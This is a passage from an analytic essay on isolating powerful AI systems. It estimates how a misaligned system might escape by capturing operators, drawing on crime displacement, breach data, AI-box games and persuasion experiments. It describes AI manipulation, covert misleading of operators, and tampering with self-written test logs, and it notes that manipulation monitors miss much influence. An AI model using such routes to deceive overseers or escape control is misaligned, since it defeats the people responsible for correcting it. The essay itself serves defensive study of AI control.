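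Joint consent should also be required only for opening a channel. The safest combination is many signatures to open a channel and one to close it. The system then has to capture every operator to get something out, whereas if shutdown also needed everyone's consent, it could keep running by capturing just one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. Bostrom and colleagues show that a single veto has a drawback, since the most pessimistic member of a group will block some actions that would have done good. For a facility whose worst outcome is takeover, some unnecessary pauses are usually acceptable.

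Dividing the three kinds of leverage among different people has much the same effect as joint consent. Takeover might require one person to pass on a misleading output, another to grant the system access and a third, in high office, to act. If five of the ten operators can do only the first, three only the second and two only the third, the chance that the system captures at least one person in every group is 1.9% at p = 9.5%, compared with 63% when capturing any one of the ten was enough. A facility that lets a single person do all three jobs loses this protection, even if the size of its staff stays the same. With a 5% common cause, even the divided facility has a 6.8% risk, mostly from the possibility that all ten believe the same false report.

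## What happens elsewhere when one route of attack is closed

The arithmetic so far does not show whether closing a system's other ways out makes its operators more likely to be captured. Criminologists have long studied a version of this question, because critics of locks and alarms object that crime just moves elsewhere. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, lists five forms of displacement: prevention may shift crime to another place, time, target, offence or tactic. An AI system that cannot get out through a software flaw and turns to its operators instead has changed its tactic, and arguably its target.

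The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which protecting one target also protects others. If burglars know that some houses on a street have new alarms but not which ones, they may avoid the whole street.

Displacement can also be partial. In one of Guerette's examples, a police project prevents 100 crimes in one area and displacement adds 50 in another, so half the benefit survives. The displaced share is

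D = extra attacks by other routes / attacks prevented on the closed route

Here D is 0.5. It is 1 if displacement is complete, 0 if there is none, and negative if benefits diffuse. If all attacks are equally harmful, the strong conclusion that isolation only moves takeover risk requires D to be 1. If some attacks are more harmful than others, counting them can mislead. Guerette calls displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, for instance by replacing an offence with a more serious one.

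### How often crime moves

In 2009 Guerette and Kate Bowers published a review of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or less rewarding instead of trying to change the people who commit them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes their method. They started with more than 200 evaluations, 102 of which looked for displacement or diffusion in some form. Those 102 yielded 574 observations, and two reviewers independently recorded whether each was consistent with either effect. The review excluded projects that consisted of targeted police tactics.

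Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Guerette's breakdown by type, which covers 572 observations, is less even.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied in the totals because of the first row. An isolated AI cannot move to another place, so the other four rows are the relevant ones. In those rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%, which makes the review less reassuring for this case than its totals alone. Evaluators still found no sign of displacement in nearly three-quarters of those observations.

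These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not D, the amount of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident judgement, and that most did not allow a comparison between the displacement and the gain. Where researchers could compare them, displacement was usually smaller than the gain. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the British Home Office, cites Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies. Displacement occurred in 33 of them but did not cancel the whole benefit in any.

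Later reviews had similar results. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits was more likely. A 2012 review by Grove and colleagues, which Morgan and colleagues also cite, found displacement and diffusion about equally common.

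Most of this research looked for crime that had moved a short distance, but displacement can go further. Morgan and colleagues describe a case in Mexico where one car model came with a hidden tracking device in a particular state. Thefts of that model fell there, and thefts of other cars hardly changed. But in neighbouring states, where the same model had no tracker, thefts of it rose. An evaluator who checked only the surrounding streets would have missed this increase.

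### Car immobilisers and the theft of keys

The case most like isolation is the electronic immobiliser, which stops a car's engine from starting without its key. Previously, thieves could force a lock and start the engine by joining wires. Britain required immobilisers in new cars from 1998, and Morgan and colleagues estimate that half of all vehicles had one by 2000. They compared seven countries and found that recorded vehicle thefts fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after each country reached that point. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the devices as effective.

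Some thieves responded to immobilisers by stealing the keys, often by breaking into the owner's house. Levesley and colleagues (2004), cited by Morgan and colleagues, found that thieves in two English police areas had used keys to take 85% of the stolen cars registered after 1997, all of which would have had immobilisers. Anyone who looked only at those cars would conclude that the danger had moved to the people holding the keys.

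The totals for England and Wales give a different impression. The table below shows the police count of vehicle thefts multiplied by the share of victims in a national survey who said the thief had used a key.

| Year | Recorded thefts | Share by key | Implied thefts by key | Implied thefts by other means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 508,450 | 9% | 46,000 | 463,000 |
| 1999 | 374,081 | 8% | 30,000 | 344,000 |
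| 2003 | 291,858 | 12% | 35,000 | 257,000 |
| 2008 | 147,238 | 29% | 43,000 | 105,000 |
| 2013 | 75,330 | 46% | 35,000 | 41,000 |

The share of thefts by key rose fivefold between 1995 and 2013, but their number did not clearly rise. The share grew because thefts by other means fell by about 91%. These figures are rough because the police and the survey count different things, and the survey's years run from spring to spring after 2001. The 2013 share also comes from only 43 victims, so sampling error alone means the number of thefts by key that year could have been anywhere from about 23,000 to 46,000.

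Comparing 1999, just before half of all vehicles had immobilisers, with 2008 gives more support to displacement. Thefts by key rose by about 13,000 while other thefts fell by about 240,000, so D is around 5%. But immobilisers did not cause the whole fall. Vehicle theft had started falling after 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had them, and Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the long decline to the devices. If immobilisers caused only a quarter of the fall after 1999, D rises to about 21%. It could be higher still, because without immobilisers thefts by key might have fallen along with other crime.

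Being burgled or robbed for a car key is also worse for the victim than having a parked car stolen. Morgan and colleagues conclude that immobilisers deterred all but the most committed offenders, some of whom switched to these more harmful methods. The weak conclusion about isolation is similarly that it reduces the total number of attacks, but a larger share of the remaining ones target people.

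A closed technical route may also reopen. Cleveland Police now warn car owners about relay theft, in which thieves pick up the signal from a keyless car's key from a few metres away and use it to start the car. The key can be inside the owner's house, so the thieves don't have to deal with the owner. Similarly, an air gap that stops today's AI systems may not stop later ones, so the people relying on it cannot safely assume that every future attack will come through an operator.

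### People and software flaws in computer break-ins

Intruders can break into an organisation's computers by deceiving a person or by exploiting a software flaw. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Intruders first gained access through a software flaw in 31% of them, through phishing, which uses deceptive messages, in 16%, through misused login details in 13%, and through pretexting, in which an attacker wins trust with an invented story, in 6%.

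About a fifth of breaches began with somebody deceiving a person, fewer than began with a software flaw, but 62% involved people in some way. DomainTools (2025) gives clicking on a phishing email or visiting a malicious website as examples. The two measures overlap because a break-in that starts with a software flaw may still depend on somebody's mistake later.

The share of break-ins that start with software flaws was 14% in Verizon's 2024 edition, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and 20% in the 2025 edition. The share with human involvement went from 68% to 60% and then 62%. The drop to 60% is doubtful, since Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes Verizon describing that figure as roughly the same as the year before. Human involvement has probably stayed about level, while the software share has more than doubled.

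Software had become easier to attack, which may explain why this pattern is the reverse of what displacement onto people predicts. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow repairs more than attackers' use of AI. If intruders follow the easiest route, they might well turn to people once software became much harder to attack. The shares of each kind of attack cannot show whether they would, because one share can grow without any attacker switching.

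Attackers have more clearly changed how they approach people. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on the security firm's own investigations, also puts software flaws first, at 32%. Email phishing fell from 14% of cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, rose to 11%. Mandiant notes that automated controls are much less effective against live interaction. If a facility screens its AI system's written reports but lets operators talk with the system freely, the conversations may be the weaker point.

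Organisations in these surveys generally still have connected computers, so the figures do not measure what intruders would do if the software route were completely closed.

### How well the comparison fits an AI system

Many offenders give up when a crime becomes slightly more trouble. After West Germany began enforcing its motorcycle helmet law, which meant that a would-be thief had to bring a helmet, motorcycle thefts fell by about 100,000 within six years, according to research that Morgan and colleagues cite. Some thieves seem to have switched to cars and perhaps bicycles, but not enough to offset the fall. Farrell and Brown (2015) argue that better vehicle security deterred novices in particular, since crime by adolescents fell disproportionately.

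Displacement depends on offenders being mobile and determined, and many are neither, according to the European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced* (2022). A misaligned system with a lasting aim would be unlike these offenders. If it wants one thing above all others, it may have no reason to settle for something else. It does not get tired, and it may be able to wait months for a better opportunity. Its determination makes displacement more likely, but it also has a reason to hold back, because an operator who notices and reports an attempt could get it shut down.

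A misaligned system may not have such an aim. An agent might break out of a sandbox because that is the quickest way to complete its task. Closing the route may be enough to stop such an agent, as locking a car may be enough to stop a teenager who would only take an unlocked one. The escapes of 2026 are compatible with either explanation, since an agent's use of an available flaw doesn't show what it would have done without one.

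Unlike a burglar, who can try another street, an isolated system cannot look for a facility with weaker protection. It can only change its timing, its tactics or the operator it concentrates on. Researchers know most about displacement from one place to another, which isolation prevents, and have rarely studied the kinds that remain. Changes of tactic and time together account for 80 of the 572 observations in Guerette's table.

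This protection also depends on isolating every copy of the model. If the same model serves the public elsewhere, copies with the same aims already have an easier route. Australian car thefts kept rising until 2001, although immobilisers had been spreading for a decade. Morgan and colleagues think one reason was that thieves could still find plenty of unprotected cars. Isolating one AI system may likewise do little to reduce the world's total risk while comparable systems remain connected, even if the isolated one never gets out.

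Another difference makes displacement less likely than the system's determination suggests. A thief can steal only one car at a time, so preventing one theft leaves time for another, but a system running as many copies may be able to try every route at once, so closing one would free little effort for the rest. Suppose the system has a 40% chance of succeeding through software and, independently, a 10% chance through people. The combined risk is 46%. If isolation closes the software route and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 10%. All of the remaining risk comes through people, but none of it was displaced from software. If the chance through people instead doubles to 20%, about 28% of the benefit is lost. Displacement would be complete only if that chance rose to 46%.

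Isolation could even make operators safer, which would be a diffusion of benefits. A system without a network cannot look up information about them or get outside help. But each operator may spend more hours with it than members of a larger staff would. Crime research cannot show which effect is larger, but it gives reason to doubt that closing the easier route leaves the total risk unchanged.

The people using an isolated system can also cause displacement. Verizon reports that 67% of users who access AI services from company devices use non-company accounts, and that source code is the type of material most often leaked to outside AI models in its data. If an air-gapped system is slow or awkward, its operators may take some of their questions to a connected one. That would reopen channels without any effort by the isolated system, so making the isolated system convenient to use is a security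 measure.

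## Can an AI win over a particular, prepared person?

An attack that moves from software to people succeeds only if the system can win some of them over. In experiments with thousands of volunteers, AI systems have changed people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders. But the volunteers had little reason to suspect a hostile partner, and being persuaded cost them a few pounds at most. Operators of an isolated system are probably more wary, and they could lose their careers or more by letting something out.

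A public system also has a much easier task than an isolated one. If it has a million users and one in a hundred changes their vote, it has moved 10,000 votes, no matter which users they were. A system with ten operators needs a particular person to make a particular decision. If one person in a hundred is susceptible, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the ten is. Isolation therefore prevents an AI from shifting the average opinion of a large group, but the AI can still try to win over one chosen person.

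### The AI-box games

The best-known tests of a prepared person are the AI-box games, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, began in 2002. One player acts as an AI in sealed hardware, and the other as the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. They talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Otherwise, the AI player pays the gatekeeper, who was due $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

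Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already kept to the ones for the AI player. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The gatekeeper also decides alone and without advice, so the games provide no evidence about joint consent.

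Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. After people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning the first and losing the other two.

Every gatekeeper knew what the other player was trying to do, so the games resemble an isolated facility more closely than most experiments do. The money at stake varied. The first two gatekeepers lost only $10 and $20 by giving way. The third later explained that he tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky played. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anybody with a real reason outside the game to win, and even after releasing the AI in the game, he still supported isolation as a precaution.

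Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers were a random sample, which they weren't. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who argued for isolating superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. Later opponents seemed to him mostly curious. Curious people might be easier to win over, and people publicly committed to isolation might be harder, so it isn't clear which way this selection biases the results.

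Outsiders cannot check what happened in the games, because the players agree to reveal only the outcome unless both consent to more. Yudkowsky's reason for this rule was that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether a gatekeeper gave way because of the case for release or for a reason that would not matter in a real facility, such as wanting the game to be interesting.

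Other people have played since. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player reports releasing the AI, while other gatekeepers have reported holding out. There is no complete record of these games, and a surprising loss is more likely to attract attention than a game in which the gatekeeper refuses for two hours.

In one game that the gatekeeper won, the AI player never got out. Within the story, however, it gained access to hospital databases and live video from mobile phones, and designed tiny machines that the gatekeeper's side released into the atmosphere. Yudkowsky's rules count this as a win for the gatekeeper because accepting a dangerous gift is not the same as agreeing to release the AI. In a real facility, an AI whose gift was accepted might not need to be released, so the rules make the AI player's task harder than a real system's in this respect.

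People who take the games seriously point out that the AI player was an ordinary human with two hours and a keyboard, whereas a real system might be far more capable and have months. Critics reply that a real gatekeeper would be afraid, and that Yudkowsky lost when serious money was at stake. Both points are fair, but money is an imperfect stand-in for real stakes because a bet only gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse. A real operator might also have a reason to agree, for example if the system seemed benign and people were dying of a disease it claimed it could cure. Some players have therefore argued that a game without a bet is more realistic, if the gatekeeper can imagine the situation vividly enough.

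The games count against the confident claim that anyone who decides beforehand to refuse will refuse. They can't show how often such people give in, or whether an AI could do what Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence."

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Controlled experiments can measure how often and how far people change their minds, though on questions that matter much less to them. Until recently, these experiments showed no general advantage for AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the existing comparisons of AI with human persuaders and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The results varied widely with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation, but there were few studies.

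The newest large comparison used stronger models and longer conversations, and AI was clearly more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

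The researchers sought out three groups of skilled human persuaders. For the first, they ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. The second was 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

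| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points on average and were ahead of every group they were compared with. Their leads come from more than one statistical analysis, so small differences between the rows mean little.

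The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with almost 300 words. When it had to wait a minute and a half and write only about 50 words, it did exactly as well as the debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. An isolated facility could easily impose similar limits, but it would lose the long reports it probably built the system to produce. The restricted AI also still matched the best-prepared humans in the study, so such limits reduce its influence without removing it.

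Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Operators who are experts in the subject might do better. AI still had a lead over human persuaders among participants who knew more about the issue, but it was somewhat smaller, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

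The effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these participants, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to change public opinion permanently, but it is less reassuring in an isolated facility, where an operator might need only a few minutes to pass on a file or approve a connection, and might not be able to reverse it the next day.

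### What an average reveals about one person

Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But someone near the middle of the scale can change sides after a small shift in opinion, and supporting a policy in a survey doesn't commit them to doing anything. An operator would presumably start out very unwilling to release a forbidden output, so persuading them would take a larger shift.

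An invented example shows that the average effect of persuasion is a poor guide to whether a system can win over one of its operators. Suppose each operator's willingness starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an operator acts only above 50, so the system has to move somebody by more than 45 points. Suppose also that its effect varies across people in a normal distribution with an average of 13 points, as in the experiments. If the standard deviation is 10 points, about 0.07% of operators act. If it is 20 points, 5.5% do. With ten operators, the chance that at least one acts is 0.7% in the first case and 43% in the second.

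In the same example, a human persuader with an average effect of 7 points would move 0.007% of operators across the line if people respond similarly, and 2.9% if they respond very differently. The AI's 6-point lead multiplies the risk by about ten in the first case and about two in the second. A modest average lead can be a large relative advantage with the people who are hardest to move, but the resulting risk is still small where that advantage is largest.

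AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so the result is unlikely to depend on a few gullible groups. But each subgroup result is an average, and a facility would need to know how its most susceptible operator responds.

### When giving way costs something

In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate after talking to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

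Deception is closer to what worries the owners of an isolated system. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and gave most of them a partner, either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, they randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human partners earned money by persuading participants.

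When the partner argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. These figures overstate the partner's influence, because people who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Accuracy, a better measure, was 70% for people working alone, 62% with a misleading human and 55% with a misleading Claude, so Claude lowered it about twice as much as a human did. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was also better than the earlier human partners at misleading people, but no better at leading them to the right answer.

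Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful, but this mild warning did not prevent the effect. Experience helped more. Claude's advantage over human partners began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because participants became harder to mislead. After participants had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 61% of the time instead of 73%. Human partners did not lose participants' trust in this way.

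If operators reacted the same way, the risk of capture would grow more slowly than the hours they spent with the system, so a smaller staff would be safer. But Claude argued for a wrong answer about half the time, which gave participants many chances to catch it. Operators would have far fewer chances with a system that was almost always right. Ten quiz questions also can't show how trust develops over a year, and the researchers did not test whether the false beliefs lasted.

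*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of persuasion by an AI that hides its purpose, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as getting a participant to favour one investment fund over another. They told some versions of the model to use manipulation, and gave others only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

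Both versions outperformed the cards at changing people's minds about investments and at getting them to stake part of a small bonus on their choice. On public policy, they changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations. On health supplements, the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Since no human persuaders took part, we can't tell from these studies whether a person with the same hidden goal would have done better.

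Akbulut and colleagues also measured how many of the AI's replies in the policy conversations contained manipulation. Instructing the AI to manipulate raised the share from 8.8% to 30.3%, but often made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. A monitor that looks for obvious manipulation could therefore miss much of the influence that changes people's beliefs or actions. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings from online volunteers may not apply to a weapons scientist or an intelligence officer.

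| Evidence | Warning beforehand | Cost of giving way | How long the effect lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's games | Full | $10 or $20, later much more | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | None about whether the partner was an AI | Nothing | Mostly gone after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | None about whether the partner was an AI | Up to £1 | Undetectable after 4.5 months |
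| Liu and colleagues | The partner might be an AI and might not help | Quiz earnings | Not measured after the quiz |
| Akbulut and colleagues | None, because the goal was covert | Part of a small bonus | Not measured after the session |

Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not make people much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An operator of an isolated system would also know that the system might be working against them, and these experiments did not test the effect of knowing that. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent pressed a software maintainer, who refused.

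### Whether a slight advantage is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI system would not need to be overwhelmingly persuasive to take over a state. People have taken over states before, so a system only slightly more persuasive than they were could do it through human allies. It could back many allies at once and concentrate on whichever made progress. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opening, and a patient AI could also fail for years before succeeding.

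This argument depends on having plenty of people to try and on failures being cheap. An isolated system has few people to try, and failing may be expensive because an operator can report it. Suppose that each attempt has a probability s of succeeding and a probability r of ending in a report that gets the system shut down, and that otherwise the system can try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

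s / (s + r)

If s is 1% and r is 10%, the system succeeds 9% of the time. A system that is 50% more persuasive, with an s of 1.5%, succeeds 13% of the time. But if r falls to 1%, even the less persuasive system succeeds half the time, and if nobody ever reports an attempt, it will eventually succeed. So in an isolated facility, a slight advantage over human persuaders matters less than whether the operators notice and report attempts.

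The essay also points to people who have damaged their own lives after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest the effect on one person can be far larger than the average in any experiment. But they come from hundreds of millions of users, and the essay acknowledges that the people affected are probably more prone to mental illness than average. It predicts that more people will become susceptible as models improve. That is possible, but nobody knows how fast it would happen. We can't infer from these cases how likely a group of ten screened operators is to include someone this susceptible.

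Another argument for taking the danger seriously is that an AI may have long contact with one person. A stranger in an experiment has fifteen minutes, whereas a system that someone consults every day could learn in detail what that person believes and cares about. Most people also hold conflicting opinions, so an adviser who knew them well might lead them to a conclusion they would reject if they saw everything at once. If this is right, an individual may be easier to influence than a crowd, because a message to a crowd has to suit many people.

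The evidence so far on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written for a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group found only small effects (both discussed by Akbulut and colleagues). A short profile is a poor substitute for months of conversation, so those small effects don't rule out larger ones in a long relationship.

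Sceptics think persuasion has a low limit, however much the persuader knows. Greater ability keeps improving results in chess or mathematics because the rules don't change, but people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the persuader, talk things over with colleagues and become wary when somebody presses them. Famous political leaders seldom repeated their success in a different country or period, which suggests they owed much of it to circumstances. Some sceptics add that humans have been evolving to influence one another for a very long time, which may leave a machine less room to improve on them than in mathematics.

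In their view, being able to shift a group's average behavior provides no known way to make a particular person comply. A conversation can raise the average donation because some people were already close to giving more. An operator who regards release as out of the question isn't close to agreeing, and can keep refusing without winning the argument. The two AI-box games that Yudkowsky lost are consistent with this view. The three he won count against its strongest version, but only weakly, because two of those gatekeepers had no more than $20 at stake and the third was trying not to care about the money.

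The sceptics' point about unpredictability helps operators less than it first appears to, because if nobody can predict how a person will react, the facility's managers can't be sure that the person will refuse. A system that can make several attempts needs only one to work. Unpredictability protects the facility mainly by making any one attempt likely to fail, which helps only if failure has consequences for the system.

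Much of the disagreement is also about what the system has to achieve. Getting a determined person to do something they know is forbidden is a very demanding standard, and no experiment has shown an AI meeting it. As the quiz showed, misleading a conscientious person about one fact is much easier, and an operator who relies on the system's useful advice might never notice.

### The missing study

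None of these experiments followed vetted and trained people over months. A suitable study would recruit people who hold clearances or could obtain them, train them, and have them work with an AI system for perhaps half a year. They would know that the AI might sometimes act against them, but not when, and they would lose a substantial part of their pay if they gave in to it. A second group would work for the same hours with a human adviser who had the same hidden aims as the AI. A third would work with an honest AI, so that the researchers could count false alarms as well as failures.

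Someone who worked with the system 40 hours a week would spend about 1,040 hours with it in six months, more than 4,000 times as long as a typical conversation in Hackenburg's experiments. That difference alone makes it hard to extrapolate from existing results. The quiz study only slightly supports the hope that operators would become harder to fool.

Such a study would still be gentler than the real situation. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, which limits how serious the consequences of giving in to the AI can be. The AI would also be following the researchers' instructions, whereas a misaligned system could choose when to act, or wait until the study was over.

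Another obstacle is that only a very large study could establish that trained operators are hard to win over. If none of 100 trained participants gave way, the true chance of any one giving way could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If ten operators each had a 3% chance of giving way, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did. To rule out a probability above 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 participants with no failures. A small study could still reveal that trained operators are easy to win over.

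## How loyal operators can carry a system's aims

An operator can serve a misaligned system's aims without being persuaded of anything and without knowing it. For example, an analyst might ask the system to summarise some files, find the summary as clear as the last hundred, and forward it to a superior. An engineer might install code that the system wrote and that passed every test. If the summary leaves out something important, or the code does more than the tests revealed, the operator has served the system's aims while remaining loyal, so a loyalty interview would not detect the problem.

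### Breaking a rule, believing a falsehood or following a procedure

An operator who breaks a rule for the system, for example by taking out a file that should have stayed inside, at least knows they have broken it. Colleagues may notice, a search at the door may find the file, or the operator may have second thoughts and confess. The AI-box games tested this kind of capture.

An operator who believes something false can pass it on without breaking any rules. Anyone who searches the operator at the door will find only a report the operator was allowed to carry. Someone can catch the mistake only if they know the subject well enough to recognise it and have a reason to look.

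An operator may advance a system's aims just by following a procedure, whatever the operator believes. Suppose the rules allow an engineer to release a program once the test log shows no failures, and the system writes the log. The engineer sees no failures and signs the release, as a more careful engineer would have. In the earlier arithmetic, p, the chance of capturing a given operator, would be close to 1 for anybody in that job. A second signature would add nothing if the second person read the same log. Managers can fix this only by changing the procedure, for instance by having a separate machine run the tests and write the log.

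### Trust earned by being useful

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing imagines an AI whose record of good advice helps it mislead a busy politician. It falsely tells the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. Rushing suspects that an AI could often mislead people this way without lying, by drawing attention to some facts and leaving out others.

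Both the AI's track record and its control over what people read therefore matter. Rushing lists several things that shape beliefs, including how useful a source has been, what colleagues and authorities think, and how often people hear a claim. Most of these favour an adviser that is usually right and that everybody else consults. The hardest to exploit is a person's determination to verify claims, which Rushing expects few officials to exercise. According to the essay, such an AI could get most people to accept something slightly outlandish, like the adviser's disloyalty, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

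Isolation weakens part of this argument. The politician in the example hears the false claim from several directions because staff, think tanks and constituents all use AI. An air-gapped system cannot write the constituents' emails, and its operators can read newspapers outside work. But newspapers contain little about secret matters, and the system may have read all the files when no operator has. It could therefore still control what operators read about the subjects they are there to decide.

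The commenter who compared such AIs with slanted human advisers said those advisers have not been deadly to democracies, and asked what catastrophic belief an AI could spread that they could not. The commenter also expected developers to stop AIs from saying whatever they liked about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. Rushing answered that human advisers reach few decision-makers, and that those decision-makers still do most of the important thinking themselves, whereas an AI could filter information for many officials at once. Rushing had no single catastrophic belief in mind, but thought many smaller decisions could add up to a catastrophe.

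The point about reach does not apply to an isolated system with ten operators, so the comparison with human advisers is stronger there than in the government Rushing describes, although the point about who does the thinking still applies. The commenter eventually agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to the AIs Rushing had in mind, which outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. If the commenter is right, studies of how people rely on AI advice are better evidence about operators than persuasion experiments are.

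### How often experts accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people allocate limited attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). On this account, operators who are neither lazy nor gullible can still miss an error, because double-checking a source that is nearly always right takes time from other work.

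Most of the recent experiments with experts involve doctors, who, like operators, have years of training and answer for their mistakes. But unlike operators, doctors have no reason to suspect that the system is working against them, and in most of these studies they judged invented or published cases with no patient waiting.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of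 the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined how decisions were grouped. A physician unsure of the subject might have been more likely both to misjudge a citation and to change a correct answer. Still, the citations, which are meant to help people check an answer, may have made wrong answers more convincing. The physicians with AI help were also no more accurate than the AI alone, so their review did little overall to reduce its mistakes.

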